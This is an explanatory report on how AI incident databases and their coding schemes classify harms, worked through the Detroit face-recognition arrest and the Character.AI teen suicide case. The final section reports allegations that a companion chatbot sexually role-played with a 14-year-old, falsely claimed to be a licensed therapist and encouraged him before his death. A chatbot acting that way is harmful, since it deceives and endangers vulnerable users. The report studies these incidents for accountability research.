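# Coding AI incidents in the age of generative AI, autonomous agents and frontier models

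## How AI incidents are coded

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a welfare algorithm that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, or a scam run with a cloned voice. The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Its founders borrowed from aviation and computer security, where investigators keep numbered records of accidents and software flaws. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), which finds and labels news stories automatically. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes controversies about algorithms as well as incidents.

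To find out from news stories how often face recognition has led to a wrongful arrest, someone has to describe every event in the same terms. A coding scheme is the set of fields, permitted values and decision rules for doing that. AI incident databases usually call it a taxonomy.

### From news report to record

AIID records incidents separately from the reports about them. A report is a source document, usually a news article. An incident ID is the editors' own short account of what happened, and any number of reports can be linked to it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the procedure that editors now follow.

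An editor first enters the report, with its address, author, dates and full text, and then searches the database for the same event under other names. If the event is already there, the editor attaches the report to it. A lawsuit filed a year later or a regulator's reply counts as another report about the same incident. If the event is new, the editor checks that the source describes something specific, that the harm goes beyond ordinary friction, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This last check is a loose but-for test. The system need not be the main cause, and nobody has to prove that it was defective.

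The editor then writes a title, picks a date and summarizes the event in about 500 characters. Four fields identify the parties and systems involved: the developer that built, trained or supplied the technology; the deployer that chose, ran or deliberately used it; the harmed or nearly harmed parties; and the implicated systems. "Deployer" is used broadly, covering both a police force that bought a product and an attacker who used one. The word "alleged" appears before these entries on the public page because AIID records published allegations and does not rule on them.

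Keeping one record per event soon became unworkable. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained why, using the case of face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. AIID had received at least nine reports about the system, but none described a known misidentification, so editors had no incident to attach them to. If every misidentification did become public, each would take up an editor's time. The paper proposed adding two categories. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. A variant is an incident that shares its system, causes and kind of harm with one already in the database, and editors file it under the earlier one. McGregor, Paeth and Lam already had text and image generators in mind, which can produce thousands of near-identical incidents that nobody reports.

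Formal coding comes after all of this. The coding schemes are optional, and the outside groups that contribute them remain responsible for them. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three: a harm scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a scheme for technical causes called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), and a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository that sorts cases by type of risk.

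*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) counted only 214 incidents with CSET codes and 188 with GMF codes, out of more than 750. Any statistic based on CSET's harm categories therefore described little more than a quarter of the database at that time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that no scheme had yet covered the whole database.

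### Incident, near harm and hazard

Whether an event gets into a database at all depends on the definition of an incident, and the two main definitions differ. For AIID an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The OECD's definition, which the OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives in full, leaves near harm out. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

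- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of how critical infrastructure is run;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard, in the OECD's vocabulary, is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these but has not.

AIID's "issues" are close to the OECD's "hazards", and Paeth and colleagues planned to harmonise them. The two vocabularies differ on near harm. AIID counts it as an incident, while under the OECD's wording a narrow escape with no damage can only be a hazard, so two analysts who both report "the number of AI incidents" may be counting different things.

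AIID counts an event as a near harm only if the system set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because the safeguard worked. A bank clerk stopping a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer is also a near harm. If nobody relies on a chatbot's wrong answer, the event is usually an issue or just a product error.

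*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses.

### The CSET taxonomy: what harm, and to whom

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents CSET's scheme, which starts from the harm. Hoffmann and Frase built it after CSET staff had annotated some 100 AIID incidents over about a year. An AI harm must have four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The scheme excludes any case that lacks one of these.

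An incident counts as an AI harm only if the harm is directly linked to an AI system. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. The train ran on AI, but the AI did not cause the crash, so this is not an AI harm. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona is an AI harm, because the car's model had struggled to classify a jaywalker as a pedestrian. Harm can also be directly linked to an AI system that works exactly as intended, such as a deepfake tool.

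Hoffmann and Frase then classify harm in two ways. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, lost income or a wrecked car, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm or discrimination, cannot be observed directly, even where its effects can. They also separate harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, from harm issues, in which it reasonably could have. For AIID, CSET added the near-miss, a harm issue in which harm came especially close to occurring. For example, if the angle of the sun keeps a self-driving car from detecting a red light and the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue but not a near-miss.

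In the AIID version of the scheme, tangible harm (injury, financial loss or physical damage) requires a specific, potentially identifiable victim, while intangible harm requires only a group that a coder can characterise, for example by race or a shared experience. The version lists three categories of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights, liberties or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase left out psychological harm and privacy for the time being. They also gave up on separating intangible harm that occurred from harm that might occur, because news reports seldom give enough detail. Coders also record context, such as the sector of use, the number of people injured and how closely a human supervised the system.

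The two kinds of harm were treated differently because annotators agreed most about deaths and least about intangible harm. In one incident they discussed, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Sensible people will disagree about whether this harmed the fans or the referee, however the field is defined.

### GMF: what failed, and how sure the coder is

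GMF classifies incidents by the AI system involved. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed its three linked lists in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Goals are the system's purposes, such as translation or face recognition. Methods and technologies are what it was built with, such as a transformer neural network. Failure causes are the technical reasons for the harm, such as distributional bias, in which the training data do not match the people or conditions the system encounters in use.

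Newspapers almost always report an AI system's goal, sometimes its methods and rarely the causes of its failure. Coders using the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy therefore infer the missing information. They identify the goal from the report, then use earlier incidents with the same goal and general technical knowledge to work out which methods the system probably used. The likely methods then narrow the search for likely failure causes. Coders mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain or "potential" if it is a better-than-average guess, and record their reasons and the passage from the report that supports it.

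Pittaras and McGregor marked 51% of the labels as only "potential" in the first 41 incidents they annotated, about 12% of the database at the time. An incident had on average 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. The causes, which outsiders know least about, got the most labels. That is defensible as long as users of the data keep the "potential" marks, because the failure causes are in large part informed guesses.

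### A baseline: the arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, for the theft of five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop. He had nothing to do with it. According to NPR's *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (2020), detectives ran a grainy image from the security video through face-recognition software, which matched it to Williams. Police held him for nearly 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose Michigan branch filed a complaint over the arrest, described it in *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can't Tell Black People Apart* as the first known case of its kind in the United States.

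The AI Incident Database's *Incident 74* is the record of this arrest. Its main entries are these:

| Layer | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AIID record | Reports attached | 11 |
| | Incident date | 30 January 2020 |
| | Developer | DataWorks Plus |
| | Deployer | Detroit Police Department |
| | Harmed parties | Robert Julian-Borchak Williams; Black people in Detroit |
| | Implicated system | AI-enabled decision support systems |
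| CSET, first edition (2021) | Nature of the problem | Specification; assurance |
| | Physical system | Software only |
| | Level of autonomy | High |
| | Intended end user | Amateur |
| | Public sector | Yes |
| | Data inputs | Biometrics, images, camera footage |
| GMF | Known goal | Face recognition |
| MIT (coded by machine) | Risk | Discrimination and toxicity: unequal performance across groups |
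| | Cause, timing, intent | AI; post-deployment; unintentional |

For CSET's 2023 edition, the page shows only the incident number, but the case is easy to code by hand. Williams is the identifiable entity. Police would very likely not have arrested him without the false match, so the link between the software and the harm is direct. The harm falls under civil liberties and, given the evidence that such software makes more errors on Black faces, under differential treatment. Both categories count as intangible, which is odd given that Williams spent 30 hours in a cell. The 2023 design also does not separate intangible harms that occurred from those that might occur, so it cannot record that this one did.

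Under GMF, the goal counts as known. Distributional bias is a reasonable failure cause, but it counts only as a potential one unless someone publishes how the software performed on different groups.

The fields fit this case because the system did one thing. From the label "face recognition", a reader can tell what the system was for and much about how it could fail. A single company made the product, and one police force acted on the result. The victim was named, had a lawyer and was arrested on a known date. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, the news was added to the same record and coded as a response.

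Even this record has errors and gaps, which a careful editor could repair from published sources without adding a field. Torres (2020), in *Black man wrongfully arrested because of incorrect facial recognition*, reported from the complaint that police telephoned Williams on 9 January, three weeks before AIID's date. A second ACLU account, *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can't Tell Black People Apart*, names the Michigan State Police as the software's owner, but AIID lists that agency in none of its party fields. The autonomy code, "High", also looks wrong. It means that no human took part in carrying out the action, yet the same page tags the software as decision support, and police officers made the arrest.

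OECD AIM processes such events automatically. The OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) concerns a woman who sued over a later arrest in the same city. The monitor labelled it an incident, citing emotional distress and a violation of rights, and attributed the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse". The police denied the allegation. The OECD's definition of an incident covers both malfunction and misuse, but preventing similar arrests requires knowing which occurred.

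### Measuring agreement between coders

It is unclear whether a second coder would have given the Williams record the same autonomy code. Researchers usually test such agreement by having two people code the same sample independently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, compared coders' work on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for harm categories but only moderate for failure modes, possibly because reports describe injuries better than they describe software.

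The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two coders agree. It flatters rare categories, because two coders who almost never use a label will agree nearly all the time by leaving it off. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder applied the label at the same rate but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

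Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, offer a good example. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label how organisations and others responded to 6,893 incident entries from AIID, AIAAIC and OECD AIM, with 32 possible labels. Two people then labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's choices. One label was "Conflict of Interest Protections". For this label the model and the first annotator compare as follows:

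| | Annotator applied the label | Annotator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model applied the label | 1 | 5 |
| Model did not | 2 | 292 |

The model and the annotator agree on 293 of 300 entries (Pₒ = 0.9767). Both apply the label to 1 entry, and both leave it off 292. The model used the label on 6 entries (2%) and the annotator on 3 (1%), so by chance both would apply it in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of cases and both would leave it off in 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, which gives Pₑ = 0.9704. Kappa is then (0.9767 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704), or about 0.21, because the observed agreement of 97.7% is only a little higher than the 97.0% expected by chance.

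A coder who never applied the label would have had higher raw agreement with the annotator, matching on 297 entries (99%), but a kappa of zero.

The result depends mainly on how rare the label is. For "Court & Law Enforcement Interventions", the same model and annotator also agreed on 293 entries, but they both applied that label to 49 entries, so chance agreement was only 0.71 and kappa was 0.92. Across all 32 labels, the two human annotators reached a pooled kappa of 0.76, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

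A low kappa on a rare label is also unstable. Against the second annotator, the same model labels had a kappa of 0.85 for conflicts of interest, because that annotator applied the label to all six entries the model had labelled and to two more. With so few positive cases, a few entries can move kappa from poor to excellent, so a study that reports kappa for a rare category should also report the four cells of the two-by-two table. Any new field for a new kind of AI incident will apply to few entries at first, so it will have this problem for a while.

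### What the fields take for granted

The Williams record works because the case meets conditions that are easy to overlook: one system, with one purpose and a known maker, harmed one identifiable person in one event.

GMF relies most on the assumption that a system has a single purpose, because its chain of inference starts from the goal. The goal "face recognition" returns a small set of similar cases with similar methods and faults. A general-purpose chatbot may draft a contract in one incident and counsel a teenager in the next, so a coder can either record the task in that incident or enter a goal too broad to narrow the lookup. The methods list has a related weakness because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, a technology-based scheme designed before the transformer era would now put most incidents under "other".

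AIID's editors encountered events without clear boundaries well before chatbots were common. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to fraud accusations against families, and some of the children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the incident began, when its harm ended, or whether each family should have its own record. The victim can also be hard to identify. Another AIID record covers YouTube recommendations that reportedly pushed claims of election fraud to the people most inclined to believe them. Any harm was to public life, and perhaps no single viewer could show an injury.

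Generative AI violates the assumption that a system's maker is known more often than it violates any other. Customers adapt large language models and build them into their own products, so the developer field may need two or three names where the Williams record has one. Paeth and colleagues add that the facts about such a system may not exist in any fixed form, because its behaviour depends on text from users that may not have been logged. For a deepfake, there may be no name to enter in the developer field. There may also be no technical failure to code, since the tool did what its user wanted and GMF has no failure cause for software that works.

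## How the main schemes were revised for generative AI

By 2025, systems that generate video, voice or images accounted for around half of the incidents reported to AIID, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The main schemes changed over the same period, though not always because of generative AI. CSET rewrote its harm scheme to make coding more consistent, then stopped coding incidents. The MIT tracker and the OECD had language models do the coding and added categories, while GMF changed little. A group at Carnegie Mellon University built a new scheme based only on generative AI incidents.

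### CSET: psychological harm drops out

CSET's first edition, from 2021, included psychological harm as a value in its harm type field. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows that coders chose it for 18 of the 100 incidents they annotated. It was the second most common type, after harm to social or political systems (19) and ahead of harm to physical health (17).

The second edition, which divides harm into tangible and intangible, has no field for psychological harm. Hoffmann and Frase explain that such harm is hard to code. If a child watches a violent video on YouTube, an onlooker can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which may occur even if the child never cries. They recorded three other kinds of intangible harm because these were fairly frequent in AIID, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to judge from a news report. Psychological harm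 was frequent enough in the first edition's counts to qualify, so they probably left it out because it was hard to judge. They wrote that future editions might add it, but CSET stopped annotating before that happened.

Coders can still record some signs of such harm under the second edition. In its field list, reproduced on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, detrimental content includes insults and material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. Other fields record whether the incident particularly affected a minor and how many people died or were injured. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to starve herself, a coder could record the messages, her age and any physical injury, but would have to put her distress or her dependence on the chatbot in the free-text notes.

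Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET developed the second edition and applied it to nearly 300 incidents, somewhat more than the 214 that Paeth and colleagues counted in AIID. The public documentation does not list these incidents, so it is unclear how many involved chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which left coders about a year and a half to include incidents involving the new chatbots. The work ended before October 2024, when a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, so it could not cover that lawsuit or anything later. For chatbots, the second edition therefore provides mostly definitions and little data.

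### The MIT tracker: from ten categories to thirteen

The MIT tracker adopted CSET's categories and used a language model to assign the codes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each AIID incident. In the first call, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms and assigned the type of risk. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the news reports had been distorting the ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every code.

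There were ten categories at first:

- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage;
- toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and privacy infringement.

This list restored privacy but still had no category for psychological harm. The current version, set out in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maintainers say only that they added these categories for the tracker. Chatbots or image generators can readily cause all three harms, which is presumably why the maintainers added them.

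Each harm category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a negligible rating for psychological harm may mean only that no journalist mentioned any. The scale rates single incidents and leaves out harms that build up across many events.

In 2025 Mylius spot-checked the model's codes and estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. Errors were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, so the model's ratings of psychological and epistemic harm may be less reliable.

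The MIT AI Risk Repository now states that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and says that an article is forthcoming. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two experts who read the reports independently. Matching human agreement is a sensible target, but its value depends on how well the humans agree. If two experts reach a kappa of only 0.4 on psychological harm, a model can match them and still be unreliable. An average across all thirteen categories could also hide low agreement in one of them, so the agreement for each category matters more.

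### The OECD: an automated pipeline and a reporting form

OECD AIM sorted news with traditional machine learning until November 2024 and has used language models since then. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as of September 2025, but the OECD may have replaced some of the models since.

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, such as generative AI or facial recognition.
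2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same two models then label the individual articles from their full text. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label, so an "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them describe one.
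4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type, severity, affected parties and country. It works from three articles, each from a different highly ranked outlet.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, it becomes a new entry.

AIM's pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The OECD warns that an article published later is likely to become a separate event. AIID's editors attach a lawsuit to the original incident however late it comes. A chatbot case that first makes the news as a lawsuit, and again with each court ruling, could therefore be one incident in AIID and several in AIM.

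The OECD collects many incidents and hazards and defines them loosely. Its methodology gives a rate of around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and in September 2026 it listed about 17,600 in total. One of the latest was a public warning by China's minister of state security that foreign actors were using generative AI and deepfakes for espionage and disinformation. AIID's editors would probably have rejected this entry because they require a specific event.

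The OECD's other revision is a form for people who report incidents directly. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, argue that countries should agree on common fields before they set up their own reporting systems, because aligning them afterwards would be costly. They collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, AIID, an OECD portal on product recalls, and AIM. They included the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 that supplied important details the first ten missed, for a total of 29.

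Seven of these are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The rest are optional, including the date and the name of the system.

The OECD introduces the framework in *From deepfake scams to biased AI* with a case involving synthetic media. Scammers used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt, and she sent them 830,000 euros. Under harm type, a coder can select both "economic/property" and "psychological". The system's task is "content generation", and its link to the incident is intentional misuse. The coder can leave the tool's name and developer blank if they are unknown. AIM's older fields could have recorded much of this, but the form also lets the person reporting the incident explain how the misuse worked.

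Several other criteria suit generative AI. The listed tasks include "interaction support/chatbots", and a checkbox marks incidents that arose from several AI systems interacting. The field for usage rights has values for open-source licences, which would help with open-weight models. An optional field is for the steps needed to reproduce the incident, where a user could paste the prompts that led to a harmful answer.

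Two of the form's choices fit less well. The form puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" under one value, although the annex describes them separately. An incident in which a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool would get the same code as one in which someone uses face recognition to spy on others, and the submitter could explain the difference only in the text box. The form also has a single field for the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, whereas AIID records developers and deployers separately. Investigators need that distinction early when a company builds a chatbot on another firm's model.

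Perset and colleagues took all 88 candidate criteria from four existing frameworks, so their list did not include any field that all four lacked, such as whether the user had jailbroken the model.

### GMF: new tags, no revision

GMF's maintainers have announced no revision for language models, and its structure has not changed since 2022. Its vocabulary has grown, however. Pittaras and McGregor left the set of tags open so that coders could add one when an incident needed it.

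In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed "Chatbot" as the known goal of 18 incidents, compared with 37 for autonomous driving and 24 for face recognition. "Code Generation" and "Voice Generation" each appeared once, as potential goals. "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models, was a potential technology in 33 incidents, and "Misinformation Generation Hazard" was a known failure cause in 36. The page displays only the most common values in each field, so rarer tags for language models may exist.

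Adding tags takes little work and leaves the old codes intact, but it does not fix the chain of inference that GMF relies on. A scripted customer-service bot and a large language model could both have the goal "Chatbot", so earlier incidents with one will mislead a coder about the other. Even with the new tags, GMF still has no cause code for deliberate misuse.

### Carnegie Mellon: a scheme built from 499 incidents

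Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon treated use of the system as a possible failure in its own right. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, they wrote that a failure can lie in the technology, in its makers or users, or in the institutions around it. They combined AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and kept only the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They excluded AIM because its entries are collected automatically and it defines incidents more broadly.

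Two authors coded each incident for the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that contributed. They started with lists from earlier taxonomies of harms and failures, and revised the lists as they read the incidents. The revised lists contain 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in 4 categories.

| Failure category | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
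|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, i.e. false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

An incident can appear in more than one row. About 60% of incidents involved a failure of use, and 40% involved malicious use specifically. Text was the most common output, with 219 incidents, followed by images with 93 and video with 76.

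The largest harm category was autonomy, with 178 cases, including 108 of impersonation or identity theft and 69 of lost intellectual property or personality rights. Political and economic harm followed with 106. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Allowing several failures per incident is also useful because, when a lawyer files invented citations, the coder can record both the model's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check the citations.

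The dataset has a separate category for psychological harm, with 69 cases. Of these, 46 involve sexualisation, mostly pornographic images made without the subject's knowledge. Only 5 involve emotional distress and 1 involves addiction, so the dataset offers little to researchers studying how chatbots affect their users. Li and colleagues acknowledge that databases of single events tend to miss harm that accumulates, and that sensational topics such as deepfakes may be overreported.

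A more serious problem is the coders' rule of assuming the worst case when a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred. In one incident a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong and had caused her significant harm. The counts therefore mix realized harm with harm the coders assumed, and no field separates the two. The coders also settled every disagreement by discussion, and their account of the method includes no kappa or other measure of how often they had disagreed.

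### Extending a scheme or starting again

A new scheme can fit the incidents more closely, as the 301 failures of use show. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which catalogues flaws in AI systems, also chose to rebuild its scheme. Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, explains that the database began when most AI systems made narrow decisions, and that general-purpose models and agents have since changed what can go wrong. The drawback of rebuilding is that old and new figures no longer measure the same thing.

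Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm fell on the person using the system and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but the earlier study used a different scheme and had language models do the coding, which may explain some of the difference. Measuring how much would require coding both sets of incidents in the same way.

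Extending a scheme does not guarantee comparability either. Psychological harm has moved in and out of the schemes as follows:

| Scheme | Year | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | 2021 | A harm type, used for 18 of 100 incidents |
| CSET, second edition | 2023 | No field in the AIID version |
| MIT tracker, original version | 2025 | Not among the ten categories |
| OECD reporting framework | 2025 | A harm type |
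| Li and colleagues | 2025 | One of twelve categories, with 69 cases |
| MIT tracker, current version | 2026 | One of thirteen categories |

A chart that joined the two CSET editions would misleadingly show psychological harm disappearing in 2023, just as chatbots became popular. In the autonomy field, the first edition rates a system that acts without human involvement as "High", while the second rates it as level 1 of 3, as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows. Merging the two fields without converting the values would reverse the scale.

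One remedy is to map the categories of one scheme onto those of another. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) says new taxonomies should ideally allow this, and gives preference to organisations that will maintain their scheme and keep applying it to new incidents. But mapping only works from finer categories to coarser ones. A researcher can count sexualisation and emotional distress as psychological harm, an old CSET category, but cannot split the 18 incidents in that category without rereading them.

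Language models make it practical to reread old incident reports, which Mylius gives as a main reason for automating the work. The MIT tracker applies one scheme to incidents from every year, so its finding that the share of intentionally caused incidents has risen each year since 2021 does not result from a change of categories. The OECD is relabelling its entries from before November 2024 to get the same consistency. However, the coding then depends on the model as well as the scheme. Mylius's tool used whichever version of Claude Sonnet was the latest, and a newer version may code the same report differently, so maintainers need to record the version and recode the whole archive when they change it.

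For harm categories, extending the scheme and recoding old incidents looks better on balance than starting over, because the new values mostly fill gaps in a list that otherwise works. The case for redesign is stronger for failure causes, because adding technical tags to GMF will not make it a record of misuse. In both cases, the maintainers should keep the old codes and have people code a sample of incidents under both versions to show how much of any apparent trend comes from the scheme change. Recoding still cannot recover what the original reports left out, such as how a chatbot's users felt if a journalist covering it in 2019 never asked.

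## Psychological harm and dependency: the Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. The app lets people chat with fictional characters whose lines come from a language model. Over the next ten months he grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and on 28 February 2024 he died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The AI Incident Database lists his death as *Incident 826*, with 38 reports attached.

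If Garcia is right, the harm resulted from months of conversation in which the chatbot may have worked much as its makers intended. Nobody has identified a single error comparable to the false match that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

### What Garcia alleges and what the company answers

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her son's companion chatbot engaged in sexual role play, presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that it never told him to talk to a human when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that on his last night it urged him to "come home" to it. She also accused the company of designing its chatbots to hook children, with humanlike mannerisms, constant validation, long conversations and a memory for personal details.

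In its motion to dismiss, quoted by the think tank AEI, the company argued that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, bars negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In such a motion, a defendant argues that the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true, so the company neither admitted nor disputed those facts. In a public statement reported by the Free Speech Center, the company said it cared deeply about its users' safety.

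In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She was ruling on the complaint and had heard no evidence, so the defects were still only allegations. Garcia had also sued Google, where engineers first built the underlying model. Goldman sharply criticizes the decision in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and points out several places where the facts could look different later, including what Google knew about the product's risks.

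In January 2026, before the case reached that later stage, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases.

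Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company has since chosen a buyer for the platform, and a court will hold a hearing on the sale on 7 and 8 December. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), so the new owner will not receive the conversations most relevant to cases like this one.

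A coder can treat the boy's age, his use of the app, the main dates and his death as established. No court decided whether the chatbot caused or contributed to the death, and the settlement does not show whether it did, because companies settle for many reasons.

### Coding the case

None of the main schemes has all the fields that this case needs. Coded by hand, with the standing of the evidence beside each value, it looks like this:

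| Field | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | One death, 28 February 2024 | Established |
| Psychological harm | Dependency and severe decline in mental health | Alleged |
| First use | April 2023 | Reported, undisputed |
| Onset of harm | Soon after first use | Alleged |
| Duration | About ten months | Follows from the dates of use |
| Link from chatbot to death | Encouragement | Alleged, never tried |
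| User's age | 14 | Established |
| Earlier vulnerability | Unknown | Accounts differ |
| Safeguards at the time | No way to protect him or alert an adult | Alleged |

The death belongs under physical harm, and CSET's second edition would count it as tangible. If a coder chose "psychological" because a chatbot acts on people only through words, the death would be missing from any count of fatalities. Coding the death alone would also be a mistake, because it would omit the ten months before it.

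Two entries are better, each with its own date and evidence. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker allows this because it rates every category of harm separately. If another teenager goes through the same ten months and survives, that case will have the same psychological code, so an analyst can find both cases together.

CSET's test of a direct link to the AI system gives different results for different harms, so a single yes or no for the whole incident hides those differences. The link is direct for sexual messages sent to a minor, because the chatbot's output is itself the harmful content. Dependency develops through repeated use, so both the chatbot's design and the user contribute to it. The link to the death is less direct, because the death came about through the boy's own act and other circumstances in his life may have contributed.

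It is unclear whether Garcia's son was vulnerable before he started using the app or became so afterwards. Garcia's lawsuit alleges that his mental health declined after he started using it. JURIST reports only that he had been struggling with his mental health when the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. Both accounts can be true, but a single "vulnerable user" box would not distinguish a condition that existed before he used the chatbot from one that developed during its use.

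Age is easier to code. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought teenagers were particularly at risk, partly because they may struggle to understand what a chatbot cannot do. CSET's field for minors covers age but not other kinds of vulnerability.

A scheme built around technical faults records missing safeguards badly. GMF, for example, has no obvious failure cause for a chatbot that stayed in character when it should have stopped. Conway's ruling mentioned the lack of age checks and reporting tools among the alleged defects. Character.AI later added parental controls and barred under-18s from open-ended chat, which shows that such measures were feasible, though not that they would have saved him. A safeguards field should therefore list each measure as present, absent or unknown on the date of the harm, and record later additions as a response.

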